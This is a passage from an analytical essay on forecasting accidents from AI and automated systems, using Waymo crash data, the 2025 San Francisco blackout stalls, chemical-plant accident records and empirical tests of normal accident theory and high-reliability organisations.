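In an invented example, 10,000 assistants each have a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per year, and 20 controllers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected number of accidents per year is 0.01 for the assistants and 0.02 for the controllers, so the controllers make up 0.2% of deployments but account for two thirds of expected accidents. Adding another 10,000 assistants would double the number of deployments but raise expected accidents only from 0.03 to 0.04 a year. Adding 20 controllers instead would raise them to 0.05, with only 0.2% more deployments.

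A large number of deployments can also outweigh structure. In this example, one controller carries the same risk as 1,000 assistants, so a million assistants would add one accident a year, fifty times as many as the 20 controllers. This is the best argument for counting deployments. Companies can put assistants on millions of computers, and an analyst can find out roughly how many there are, whereas a controller's one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident is usually a guess.

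When every deployment has a similar chance of an accident, the expected number of accidents is roughly the number of deployments times that chance. This holds whether or not failures are independent, but independence affects how accidents cluster. For example, if 1,000 cars each have a one in a thousand chance of stalling on any day, one car stalls per day on average. If they stall independently, ten or more will stall on the same day about once in nine million days. If a shared cause stops all of them on one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but the whole fleet blocks the streets at once roughly every three years.

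An analyst can correct the sum by treating the fleet as one more deployment with its own chance of failing as a whole, but can't work out that chance from the number of cars.

### Crash rates of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are probably the best test of the count-based forecast, because a fleet consists of many nearly identical deployments and its operator knows how far they have driven. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

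| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from average human drivers over the same distance. The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles. Waymo's analysts weight these rates towards the districts where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because, according to a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. The analysts count every crash, regardless of fault.

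In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million of these miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the comparison's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than human drivers.

The figures also allow a small test of how well miles driven predict crashes. At the end of 2025, in an earlier edition of its data page, Waymo reported 170.7 million miles in four cities and 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. Its cars drove about another 92 million miles in those cities over the next six months. Multiplying the old rate by the new miles predicts about 65 more injury crashes, but the published rates imply a little over 50. The forecast was about a fifth too high, which is good for such a simple method.

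The number of deployments predicts accidents here because each deployment has a similar chance of one. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Human drivers' injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but that gap is still far smaller than the thousandfold one in the invented example.

The comparison has several limits. Waymo produces it, although the company takes its crash data from reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data so that others can check it. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and the method cannot adjust for the time of day. Waymo says that its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes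 alone.

The rates apply only to the kind of driving that produced them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Multiplying freeway miles by a crash rate from city streets could not have predicted that problem.

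### The San Francisco power cut

Crash statistics leave out cars that block a road without a collision. Waymo's analysts count an unexpected stop only if another vehicle hits the stopped car, so their rates don't capture what happened on 20 December 2025. That day a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests piled up. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It reported that they had little trouble for the first few hours, but that at about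 5 p.m. the requests far exceeded their usual number and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

The filing lists 1,593 stops in those eleven hours that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition, which requires that the car cannot proceed without outside help. Some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, and in over 96% of all the stops the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals in its account of a March 2026 hearing. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

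Every car was following its instructions, and the weak point was the staff who answered the requests. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that, at the hearing, Waymo said about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each person on duty. That may be enough staff in normal conditions.

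Some invented rates show how quickly 70 staff can become too few. If each of 2,500 cars sends one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 42 staff are busy. If the 829 cars in the blackout start sending four questions an hour, keeping up would take 83 staff, so the queue grows until the surge ends. Nothing looks wrong until all 70 are busy, which may be why the trouble began five hours after the first lights went out.

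The remote staff were a common-mode connection that Waymo had introduced for safety. The company says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution when it began operating and that they worked in smaller power cuts. It was still adapting them to its larger fleet. The growth in *n* had raised the chance that the whole fleet would fail together, so the two factors in the calculation were not independent.

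Bianchi and colleagues had proposed a similar safeguard to keep coupling loose in a car that combines self-driving software with a language model. Their design has a screen on which the user confirms each operation. But if one small group of employees has to confirm for every car, that step couples the cars to one another. Having passengers confirm would avoid this, although a passenger may not know whether it is safe to go.

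Experts disagree about the remedy. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, says the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blames the rules that require one. His approach would loosen the coupling by letting each car act alone. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup for remote operations, which would add slack to the system the cars share. Waymo has done some of both. It now marks blackout areas so that its cars send staff fewer requests, and an internal alert tells staff when requests suddenly rise.

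These changes should help with the next power cut, but other shared causes remain. In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, the mayor of San Francisco asked for statewide standards for self-driving cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters after the blackout that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Hundreds of stationary cars would do far more harm in an earthquake than in a blackout. Shared software can also make many machines fail at once in other industries, as when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in 2024.

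### Slow adoption in dangerous uses

Even if a few kinds of deployment are far more dangerous than the rest, severe accidents may stay rare because those kinds stay rare. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from people adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. They think adoption is slowest in safety-critical uses.

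Their evidence includes about 50 applications that predict individual people's behavior or outcomes, such as tools for criminal risk and insurance. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay largely to safety, because it is harder to test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

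The sepsis tool also counts against their argument, because hospitals were already using it when its faults came to light. But they don't claim that bad products never get through. They argue that an AI system usually has to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and that companies with poor safety records lose business. Regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise eventually closed. Waymo, which had a more cautious reputation, went on to lead the market.

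Slow adoption lowers the sum by keeping *n* small wherever *p* is large and giving engineers time to reduce *p* before *n* grows. This depends on regulators and buyers recognising dangerous uses by their structure and holding them back, so a forecaster who counted every deployment alike would miss the effect.

Waymo's history partly supports the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and the injury rates suggest that the time was well spent. After that, the service grew fast. It went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, by eWeek's figures, and the total distance driven grew by more than half in the first six months of 2026. A confirmation procedure that suited the small fleet failed in the large one. A technology that was approved slowly can still grow fast, and that growth can expose weaknesses that its deployments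 share.

Some uses also face lower barriers than others. Robotaxi companies need a permit, as do medical device makers in many countries, but an office manager can let an AI agent delete files without asking a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unreliable agents cost their users money, which slows adoption without any law. This works best when the user who takes the risk also bears the losses from failure.

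They acknowledge exceptions. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that competition could push companies to deploy too early, though they expect industry-by-industry regulation to contain this. They also imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and whose misbehaviour destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Each device would be a low-risk deployment by itself, so slow adoption in dangerous uses wouldn't prevent such an accident. The danger comes from huge numbers of devices sharing one agent.

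In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they use slow adoption to forecast AI's effects on jobs. Their argument about deliberate misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Slow adoption limits accidents but not attacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

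### Easy availability

Bianchi and colleagues give more weight to the number of deployments than Perrow did. Few people have the resources to build a reactor or a dam, but anyone with a computer and some skill can download an AI model and run it. They argue that this easy availability "exponentiates the risk probability", because failures can start anywhere in the world instead of at one site. They add that speed has a similar effect, since a model that produces more output than a person makes more errors in the same time, even if its error rate is the same.

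The word "exponentiates" is too strong. If deployments fail independently, doubling their number doubles the expected number of accidents and less than doubles the chance of at least one. Expected accidents grow faster than the number of deployments only if the deployments affect one another or the chance of an accident per deployment also rises.

The second possibility, that the average chance of an accident per deployment rises with the number of deployments, seems more important. The company that builds a reactor has engineers, inspectors and insurers, but when a technology is easy to get, later adopters may have none of these. Bianchi and colleagues say that organisations running high-risk technology need to be extremely dependable, and that this becomes less likely as their number grows rapidly, though they do not measure the effect. Wide availability can also help prevent accidents,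 because more users find more faults, and a fault reported early in a harmless use may never reach a dangerous one.

Availability is a better guide to the number of accidents than to the severity of the worst one. A million people using a text generator can produce a great many errors, but downloading a model does not give them control of a hazardous system such as a chemical plant.

### What incident databases can show

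For AI in general, the best-known collections of accident records depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from the public, mostly based on news reports, and the OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents from news articles. These records can prove that a kind of failure has happened and show how it unfolded. They are weak evidence of how often it happens, because a failure is usually recorded only if a journalist hears of it and finds it interesting.

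The number of recorded incidents depends on the number of deployments, the chance that each one fails, and the share of failures that people record. Suppose a database gains 200 incidents one year and 400 the next. If people recorded 10% of incidents in the first year and 15% in the second, the true number rose from 2,000 to about 2,670. If the use of AI also tripled between those years, the number of incidents per use fell by more than half, even though the number recorded doubled.

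A count of incidents becomes a rate only when it is divided by the amount of use in which they happened. For example, in the four cities with figures for both dates, Waymo's injury crashes rose from about 122 to about 175 between December 2025 and June 2026, while the overall rate per mile fell slightly.

Choosing a denominator is harder for other kinds of AI than for cars, which have miles. For an AI agent, it could be tasks, hours, actions or dollars spent, and each would give a different trend. Even for cars, the rate depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. For every million miles driven in the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo warns that comparing one company's crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous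 as it is.

A simple count of reports would make automated cars look worse than human drivers even if they were equally safe. Companies that run automated cars in the United States have to report even minor collisions to the federal regulator, whereas drivers fail to report an estimated 60% of crashes that damage only property. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile an hour.

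Outsiders find out much less when no rule requires publication. At a utilities commission meeting in January 2026, Waymo's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company gave the figure three weeks later but kept claiming confidentiality for similar data in its regular reports. In March it declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic. A structure-based forecast would most need the details that remained secret, including the ratio of remote staff to cars.

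Reports can also mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops by at most 829 cars. A database that copied SFCTA's figure would count nearly twice as many cars as were involved.

Harms that nobody traces to an AI system leave a wider gap. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people can usually tell when a transport product has failed, whereas researchers still dispute whether social media recommendation algorithms caused the harms that critics blame on them. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Close calls could be the most useful records for forecasting, but they rarely make the news because nobody is injured.

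Safety managers often hope that frequent small incidents will warn them of rare large ones, which is reasonable when both have the same causes and luck decides how bad each one is. Many road crashes are like this, and Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers at every level of severity in the table. The power cut was different. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* notes that city officials had recorded dozens of cases in which self-driving cars stopped and blocked traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Those cases showed that a stopped car can delay a fire engine, but counting them would not have revealed that a blackout could cause hundreds of cars to request help from the same 70 people.

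There are almost no records of the rarest accidents to count. In the invented example, 20 controllers that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a severe accident per year would together have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one. If each controller's yearly chance were ten times smaller, the figure would be about 98%. Ten years without a severe accident is likely in both cases, so it does little to help an analyst tell them apart. To learn more about the controllers, the analyst would have to look at how the plants are built, or at many more plants.

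## Statistical and laboratory tests of normal accident theory

Testing whether complexity and coupling predict accidents requires scoring many plants on both and comparing the scores with each plant's accident record, including plants that had no accidents. Perrow complains in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators who find two conditions present after an accident blame it on them, and nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Much of the evidence for his own theory has this weakness because it consists of case histories.

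Few researchers have made the comparison. Seventeen years after Perrow's book, Frederick Wolf noted in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few tests of its theory.

### Wolf's index of refinery complexity

Wolf had already tested the theory in his doctoral research on 36 oil refineries that operated from 1992 to 1997. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, describes how he did it. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of process units joined by pipes. At the nodes, where pipes and units meet, operators monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. He estimated how many states each parameter could be in and multiplied all the numbers together:

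*C* = the product of *Q*ᵢⱼₖ over every unit *i*, node *j* and parameter *k*

Here *Q*ᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of one parameter, and *C* is the greatest number of states the whole refinery could be in. A node with three parameters that can each be low, normal or high has 27 possible states. Ten such nodes together have 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible states.

Wolf judged coupling by the type of process. Continuous processes run in a fixed order with little slack, so he classed them as more tightly coupled than batch or semi-continuous ones, which leave operators more freedom over timing and sequence. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. Perrow wrote that this line of work "supports and even extends" his theory.

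It is less clear that the index measures complexity. Suppose every parameter has *s* possible states and a refinery has *N* parameters. The index is then *s*ᴺ, and its logarithm is proportional to *N*, so ranking refineries by the index would be the same as ranking them by size. Larger refineries also have more pumps, valves and joints that can leak. If each joint leaks once in a thousand years, a refinery with 30,000 joints has about 30 leaks a year and one with 10,000 has about ten, even if no failure interacts with another.

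The formula also leaves out how the parts are connected. Ten nodes in a row get the same score as ten nodes that all affect one another, if they have the same parameters and states. Multiplying the states also assumes that every parameter can vary independently. If a rise in one temperature always raises a pressure elsewhere, the refinery can be in fewer states than the index suggests, but that hidden link might confuse its operators.

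Wolf's index probably still captures some of what Perrow meant by complexity, because refineries with more cross-connections usually have more nodes. It could also be useful as a measure of size, since a forecaster who only counted refineries would assign the same risk to large and small ones. A researcher could separate complexity from size by comparing refineries that have the same number of nodes but differ in how many of their units feed one another.

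Normal accident theory's distinctive prediction is about system accidents, in which failures interact in ways nobody had foreseen. Another problem is that Wolf counted all releases, fires and explosions, most of which were presumably component failures. A link between complexity and ordinary leaks is useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't show that failures interacted in unforeseen ways.

### Refineries short of resources

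*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that those with fewer resources had more accidental releases (p = .01). Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, two refineries with identical equipment could differ in coupling because one has spare staff and time for repairs.

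A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. As a rough guide, in a simple correlation across 70 refineries, a p-value of .01 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.3. Resources would account for only about a tenth of the variation in releases between refineries.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which uses a sample of the same size from the same years, reports that resources were also related to the rate of workplace injuries. Its analysis controlled for complexity and coupling, so resources seem to matter apart from the type of process. Surprisingly, capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly related to either releases or injuries. Refineries may spend most after an accident, which would hide any benefit, and 70 plants may be too few to detect a modest one. Perrow might say instead that new safety equipment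 adds interactions, but the other explanations are simpler.

The link with resources also has a rival explanation. A refinery short of money may have more leaks because it puts off maintenance and more parts fail, not because failures spread further once they start. Both explanations predict more releases, so a researcher would need to know how far each failure spread to tell them apart.

### The US chemical accident database

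A much larger set of records covers American facilities that store or use listed toxic or flammable chemicals above certain amounts. These facilities must file a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that includes their accidents over the previous five years. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), a report for the EPA, analysed two rounds of these filings. In the first, in 1999 and 2000, 15,145 facilities reported 1,896 accidents.

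These accidents were concentrated in a small share of facilities. About 92% of facilities had none, while 338 had more than one. The published totals imply that these 338, or 2.2% of all facilities, had 1,061 accidents, more than half the total. If every facility had faced the same risk, only about 110 would have had two or more accidents by chance, and they would have accounted for about 12% of the total. Multiplying the number of facilities by an average rate would therefore predict the national total correctly but be badly wrong about most individual facilities.

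The number of employees and a "total hazard" score both helped to predict which plants had accidents. Under 3% of facilities with fewer than ten employees had an accident in the five years, compared with nearly 30% of those with about a thousand. The total hazard score is the sum, over all chemicals on site, of the base-2 logarithm of the largest quantity held divided by the legal threshold. A plant scores 5 if it has one chemical at 32 times its threshold or five chemicals at twice their thresholds. Fewer than 4% of facilities with a score below 5 had an accident, compared with about 40% of those scoring between 50 and 150.

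Total hazard combines the number of chemicals with the quantity of dangerous material, which is close to catastrophic potential, and the number of employees measures size. Neither is one of Perrow's measures, but large plants with many chemicals are probably also more complex, so the figures are compatible with his theory without testing it. Facilities covered by the federal process safety rule had a much higher risk of accidents, and size and total hazard explained only about half of the extra risk. Complexity might explain some of the rest, but so might the particular chemicals or the age of the equipment.

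The database gives some support to Wolf's finding about resources. Among 2,023 facilities whose parent companies published their finances, each doubling of the parent's debt-to-equity ratio was associated with a 12.2% higher risk of injury (plausible range 3.5% to 21.7%). Each extra billion dollars of sales was associated with a 1.9% lower risk of an accident. Return on assets made no significant difference. These effects are small compared with the tenfold differences associated with size and hazard.

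A few events caused much of the harm. In the second round of filings, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 of the 44 workers whose deaths the facilities reported. In the first round, one release from a railway tank car in Bogalusa, Louisiana, accounted for 4,624 of the 6,057 people who received medical treatment without a hospital stay. Predicting which plants will have an accident is therefore not the same as predicting which will have a catastrophe.

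### The light control experiment

Sammarco tested whether complexity makes a system harder to understand, rather than comparing plants with their accident records. He was an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health who worked on computerised mining machinery, and he wanted a measure that designers could apply before a system was built.

The experiment in Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005) used a simulated controller for the lights in one office. The controller used five sensors to detect, among other things, whether anyone was in the room and how much daylight there was, and it adjusted two groups of lights. Users could choose settings for an occupied and an empty office or override the controls with buttons.

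Sammarco drew the system's requirements as a graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow joins two variables if one depends on the other. He then calculated 15 measures of the graph. They represented three attributes from Perrow's list for complexity, namely interconnected subsystems, common-mode connections and multiple controls. One of the measures was cyclomatic complexity, which counts independent paths through a graph:

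number of arrows − number of nodes + 2

Four nodes in a row, connected by three arrows, score 1, while the same four nodes connected by seven arrows score 5. A row of a thousand nodes still scores 1, so this measure distinguishes a long chain from a densely connected network, which Wolf's index cannot do.

Thirty-two volunteers from the institute did three sets of tasks, each with a more complex and a simpler version of the controller. Half followed one order of tasks and half another, to balance out any learning. After each set, the volunteers rated the system on a five-point scale, and observers who did not know the purpose of the study took notes that counted for 30% of the final ratings. Sammarco discarded four people's answers because they had given almost everything top marks while the observers had recorded much lower ratings.

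| Quality rated | Median rating, complex version | Median rating, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 2.42 to 2.64 | 4.38 to 4.95 |
| Observability (how well users could follow its state) | 3.79 to 4.14 | 4.38 to 5.00 |
| Usability | 3.75 to 4.04 | 4.25 to 4.67 |

The ranges cover the three sets of tasks. Complexity lowered the ratings on all three qualities, with by far the largest effect on predictability. This fits Perrow's emphasis on surprise.

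The evidence about the individual measures is weaker. Sammarco combined them into the score that best tracked the ratings and found that five of the 15 correlated with that score above his cut-off of 0.25. The strongest, a version of cyclomatic complexity, reached 0.54, and the other four fell between 0.27 and 0.32. But three sets of tasks in two versions give only six situations, very few for deciding which of 15 measures matter. Sammarco cautions that he tested one system on a fairly uniform group, mostly technical staff, and that nobody can predict outcomes from the measures alone.

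The experiment covers only the part of the theory that links structure to confusion. Sammarco recorded opinions, not accidents or the time people took to diagnose a fault. None of his measures covers coupling, and a user who misunderstands an office light can safely take a long time to work it out. A result from aviation makes it more likely that the link between structure and confusion holds elsewhere. In Vakil's study of automatic flight systems, which Sammarco cites, the mode changes with high cyclomatic complexity tended to be the ones pilots found complex.

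### Aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and dams

Perrow put nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical plants in the same dangerous quarter of his chart, but their accident records differ widely. In *Accidents, Normal*, he describes commercial flying as safer than being at home and "about as safe as anything risky can be." But because air travel was growing, he expected catastrophic accidents about once a month, most of them preventable.

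Aviation's good record shows that a system can be both interactively complex and tightly coupled and still have very low risk per use. It does not refute normal accident theory, which predicts no accident rate. Engineers may have reduced the risk partly by loosening the system, as Perrow says of air traffic control. Practice may also have helped, since airlines make so many flights that rare combinations of failures appear quickly, whereas the reactor industry had little experience at the time of Three Mile Island.

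Dams complicate the comparison for Perrow. He classes them as linear, yet he puts the death toll at the Vaiont dam in Italy at 3,000, close to his lowest figure for Bhopal, though other counts for Vaiont are nearer 2,000. The people below it had no warning. When the Grand Teton dam failed in the United States, residents had a few hours' notice and only a few died. The amount of water, the number of people below and the time they had to leave mattered a great deal to both outcomes, and complexity mattered little. This agrees with Perrow's judgment that Bhopal and the three other famous disasters he reviewed were not system accidents.

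The records also contain too few cases to show how often a near-catastrophe becomes a real one. None of the 17 American releases in twenty years that had Bhopal's potential became a disaster on that scale, but the chance of such a disaster per release could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate the country should expect a Bhopal about every seven years. A chance of 1% would also fit the record, and the interval would then be more than a century.

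Expert inspection also failed to predict an accident in one case. The Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety* (1985) noted that American chemical plants had gone nearly four decades without an accident that killed a large number of people, but that an industry survey in September 1984 had warned of a "real potential" for a Bhopal-style leak at a Union Carbide plant. A Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, apparently the same one, later leaked, and hospitals treated about 100 people. According to Perrow, federal inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the accident, then afterwards found it to be an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Risk ratings are much stronger evidence when forecasters record them before the outcome is known.

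Comparing whole sectors is a crude test, because sectors differ in regulation, experience and the amount of harm they could do. Comparing designs within one industry would hold more of these factors constant. Perrow mentions Canada's CANDU reactors, which are reportedly more forgiving than American ones and far less efficient. If more loosely coupled reactors of similar size had fewer serious incidents per year of operation, that would be better evidence for his theory than the good record of universities.

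### Hopkins's objections

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), makes five objections. The theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Its concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what the theory covers. In some crucial respects it appears to be wrong. Attempts to extend it with ideas about interest groups and power replace the theory instead of expanding it. Finally, the theory has very limited relevance to policy.

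Perrow accepts that system accidents are rare, but he defends his theory on the grounds that trying harder cannot prevent them. This defence is reasonable for a reactor that could contaminate a region, but it helps a forecaster less if the worst disasters turn out to be component failures.

The objection about definitions is the most damaging for prediction, and Hopkins was not the only one to make it. Sammarco quotes Kates, who wrote in 1986 that the lack of clear criteria made Perrow's examples seem "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective." Sammarco adds that different people can classify the same event differently. Suppose a worker switches a machine to manual control to clear a jam. When the worker switches it back, the machine resumes the automatic movement it was making before the jam and injures the worker. The worker would call this a system accident because nobody expected the movement,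 while the designer would say nothing failed because the machine did what it was built to do.

Wolf and Sammarco offer the best available answer to this objection, since each turned Perrow's concepts into numbers that another researcher could calculate. But Wolf's index applies only to refineries and Sammarco's measures to the written requirements of a computer system, and the two would rank a large plant with a simple layout differently. Their work shows that researchers can measure complexity in several ways, but not which way matches what Perrow meant.

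Hopkins's point about extensions concerns work such as Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. Sagan emphasised the limits of human reasoning and organisations' competing interests, which made training ineffective and prevented people from learning from mistakes. According to Sammarco, Sagan had not expected the theory to do well but concluded that it had strong support. Perrow treats Sagan's work as a development of normal accident theory. Hopkins has a case, though, because an organisation with bad incentives can fail to learn whether or not its equipment is complex and tightly coupled. If incentives are the main cause of accidents, a forecaster should examine them directly.

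Perrow calls for simpler and more loosely coupled systems, and cites the pools of spent fuel that some nuclear plants keep above the reactor as an example of coupling that the engineering does not require. He would also make companies bear the full cost of their accidents and move hazardous operations away from cities. These proposals are practical, so "very limited" seems too harsh. However, some of them would make sense even if his theory were wrong, because they reduce the harm from an accident whatever its cause.

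### Applying the tests to AI

None of these researchers tested AI, and some of their measures apply to it better than others. Wolf's index would be nearly useless for AI. A language model that reads a thousand pieces of text, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with about 4,700 digits. It would get the same score whether it was drafting letters or adjusting valves in a refinery.

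Sammarco's graph measures are more promising because they describe connections. They work best for software whose connections don't change, such as a controller that consults a model at one fixed step. For an AI agent, an engineer would have to graph every connection its permissions allow, which would show the worst case and might greatly overstate the complexity of most runs.

The hazard score from the chemical database would be the easiest to apply to AI, because it describes the AI system's surroundings rather than the system itself. The finding that plants shouldn't be counted as equivalent is also the best supported of these results. Among plants that otherwise looked similar in one national register, the share that had an accident varied at least tenfold with the amount of dangerous material they held. If AI deployments vary as much, counting them as equivalent will misrepresent where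 accidents are likely. This is evidence for considering hazard and size, but only indirect evidence for considering coupling and complexity.

A direct test on AI would be slow. If 100 loosely coupled deployments each had a 1% chance of a serious accident per year and 100 tightly coupled ones each had a 2% chance, about three accidents would be expected each year. By a standard rule for comparing two rates, researchers would need about 65 accidents to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than twenty years.

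Counting minor incidents would be quicker, but the chemical records show that relying on them is risky. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 facilities that filed in both rounds. The facilities' overall accident rate fell significantly, mainly because fewer accidents injured workers, but the number of accidents with consequences outside the plant did not fall.

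## Field studies of organisations that avoid accidents

Accident records leave out the days when nothing goes wrong, and those days may show why one organisation is safer than another with similar equipment. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, set out to observe such days at three operations that combined great hazards with very few failures: Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, American air traffic control, and flight operations on the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Their work founded the high-reliability school.

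### On the flight deck

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the aircraft carriers, the most extreme of the three cases. The researchers followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four different captains, through training off California and across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Several conditions made failure seem likely. The crews were young and mostly inexperienced, half the officers left every year, and almost everyone on board was replaced about every forty months. Nobody, on or off the ship, knew the content and order of every task.

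Rochlin and colleagues attribute the carriers' safety record partly to shifts in who holds authority. A carrier has a steep hierarchy, but events on the flight deck happen too fast for sailors to refer decisions up it. Any sailor who sees a danger, however junior, has a duty to stop flight operations. Officers may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right. Authority on the ship can therefore be centralised at one moment and decentralised at the next, a combination Perrow doubted was possible.

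Training is also continuous. All but the most junior people teach one job while learning another. Senior enlisted specialists, the chief petty officers, move between similar ships and bring knowledge that isn't in any manual. The manuals mostly record past errors and forbid the actions that led to them, and hardly explain how to run the ship as a whole.

Aircraft carrier crews check their own work when they set the arresting gear. A landing aircraft hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and four engines below absorb the pull. The crew has to set the engines for each aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear out the hook, and one set for too light an aircraft can let it roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen in. A mistake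 below deck can leave only one engine wrongly set, but a wrong order from the tower could affect all four, so the Navy has further checks there.

By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced chiefs recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of one in a million settings. At that rate, a ship has more than a one in three chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise* may have been no better at avoiding them than the rest of the fleet. The rate is still remarkably low for machinery that people set by hand up to a thousand times a day. But it covers only one step of a landing, and Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings as a whole have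 a relatively high accident rate.

Units on the ships also normally work below capacity so that they can take over one another's tasks, and most officers could do several other jobs in an emergency.

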